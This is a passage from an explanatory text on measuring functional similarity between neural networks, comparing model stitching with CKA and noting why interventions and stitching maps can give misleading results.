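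A second method, model stitching, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable map. If the combined network works well, the second network can use what the first one computes. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching results with CKA for image classifiers. It also tested inputs that the first network represents in the same way as ordinary test images, to see whether the second network treats them as equivalent too. CKA on these inputs could deviate considerably from the similarity indicated by stitching. Yellapragada, in a master's thesis on transfer learning, likewise found no strict relation between CKA and the similarity of networks' outputs. The experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues described earlier, in which the closest geometric match between two networks was not the most useful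 one, suggest why CKA can differ from functional similarity.

Interventions can also mislead. Removing a direction may create activations that the later layers never received in training, and this alone can make the output worse. The trainable map used in stitching can learn a new way to use the first network's information, so a successful stitch doesn't prove that the two networks originally computed the same thing. A simpler map reduces this risk but may fail to connect two networks that differ only in how they arrange the same information.
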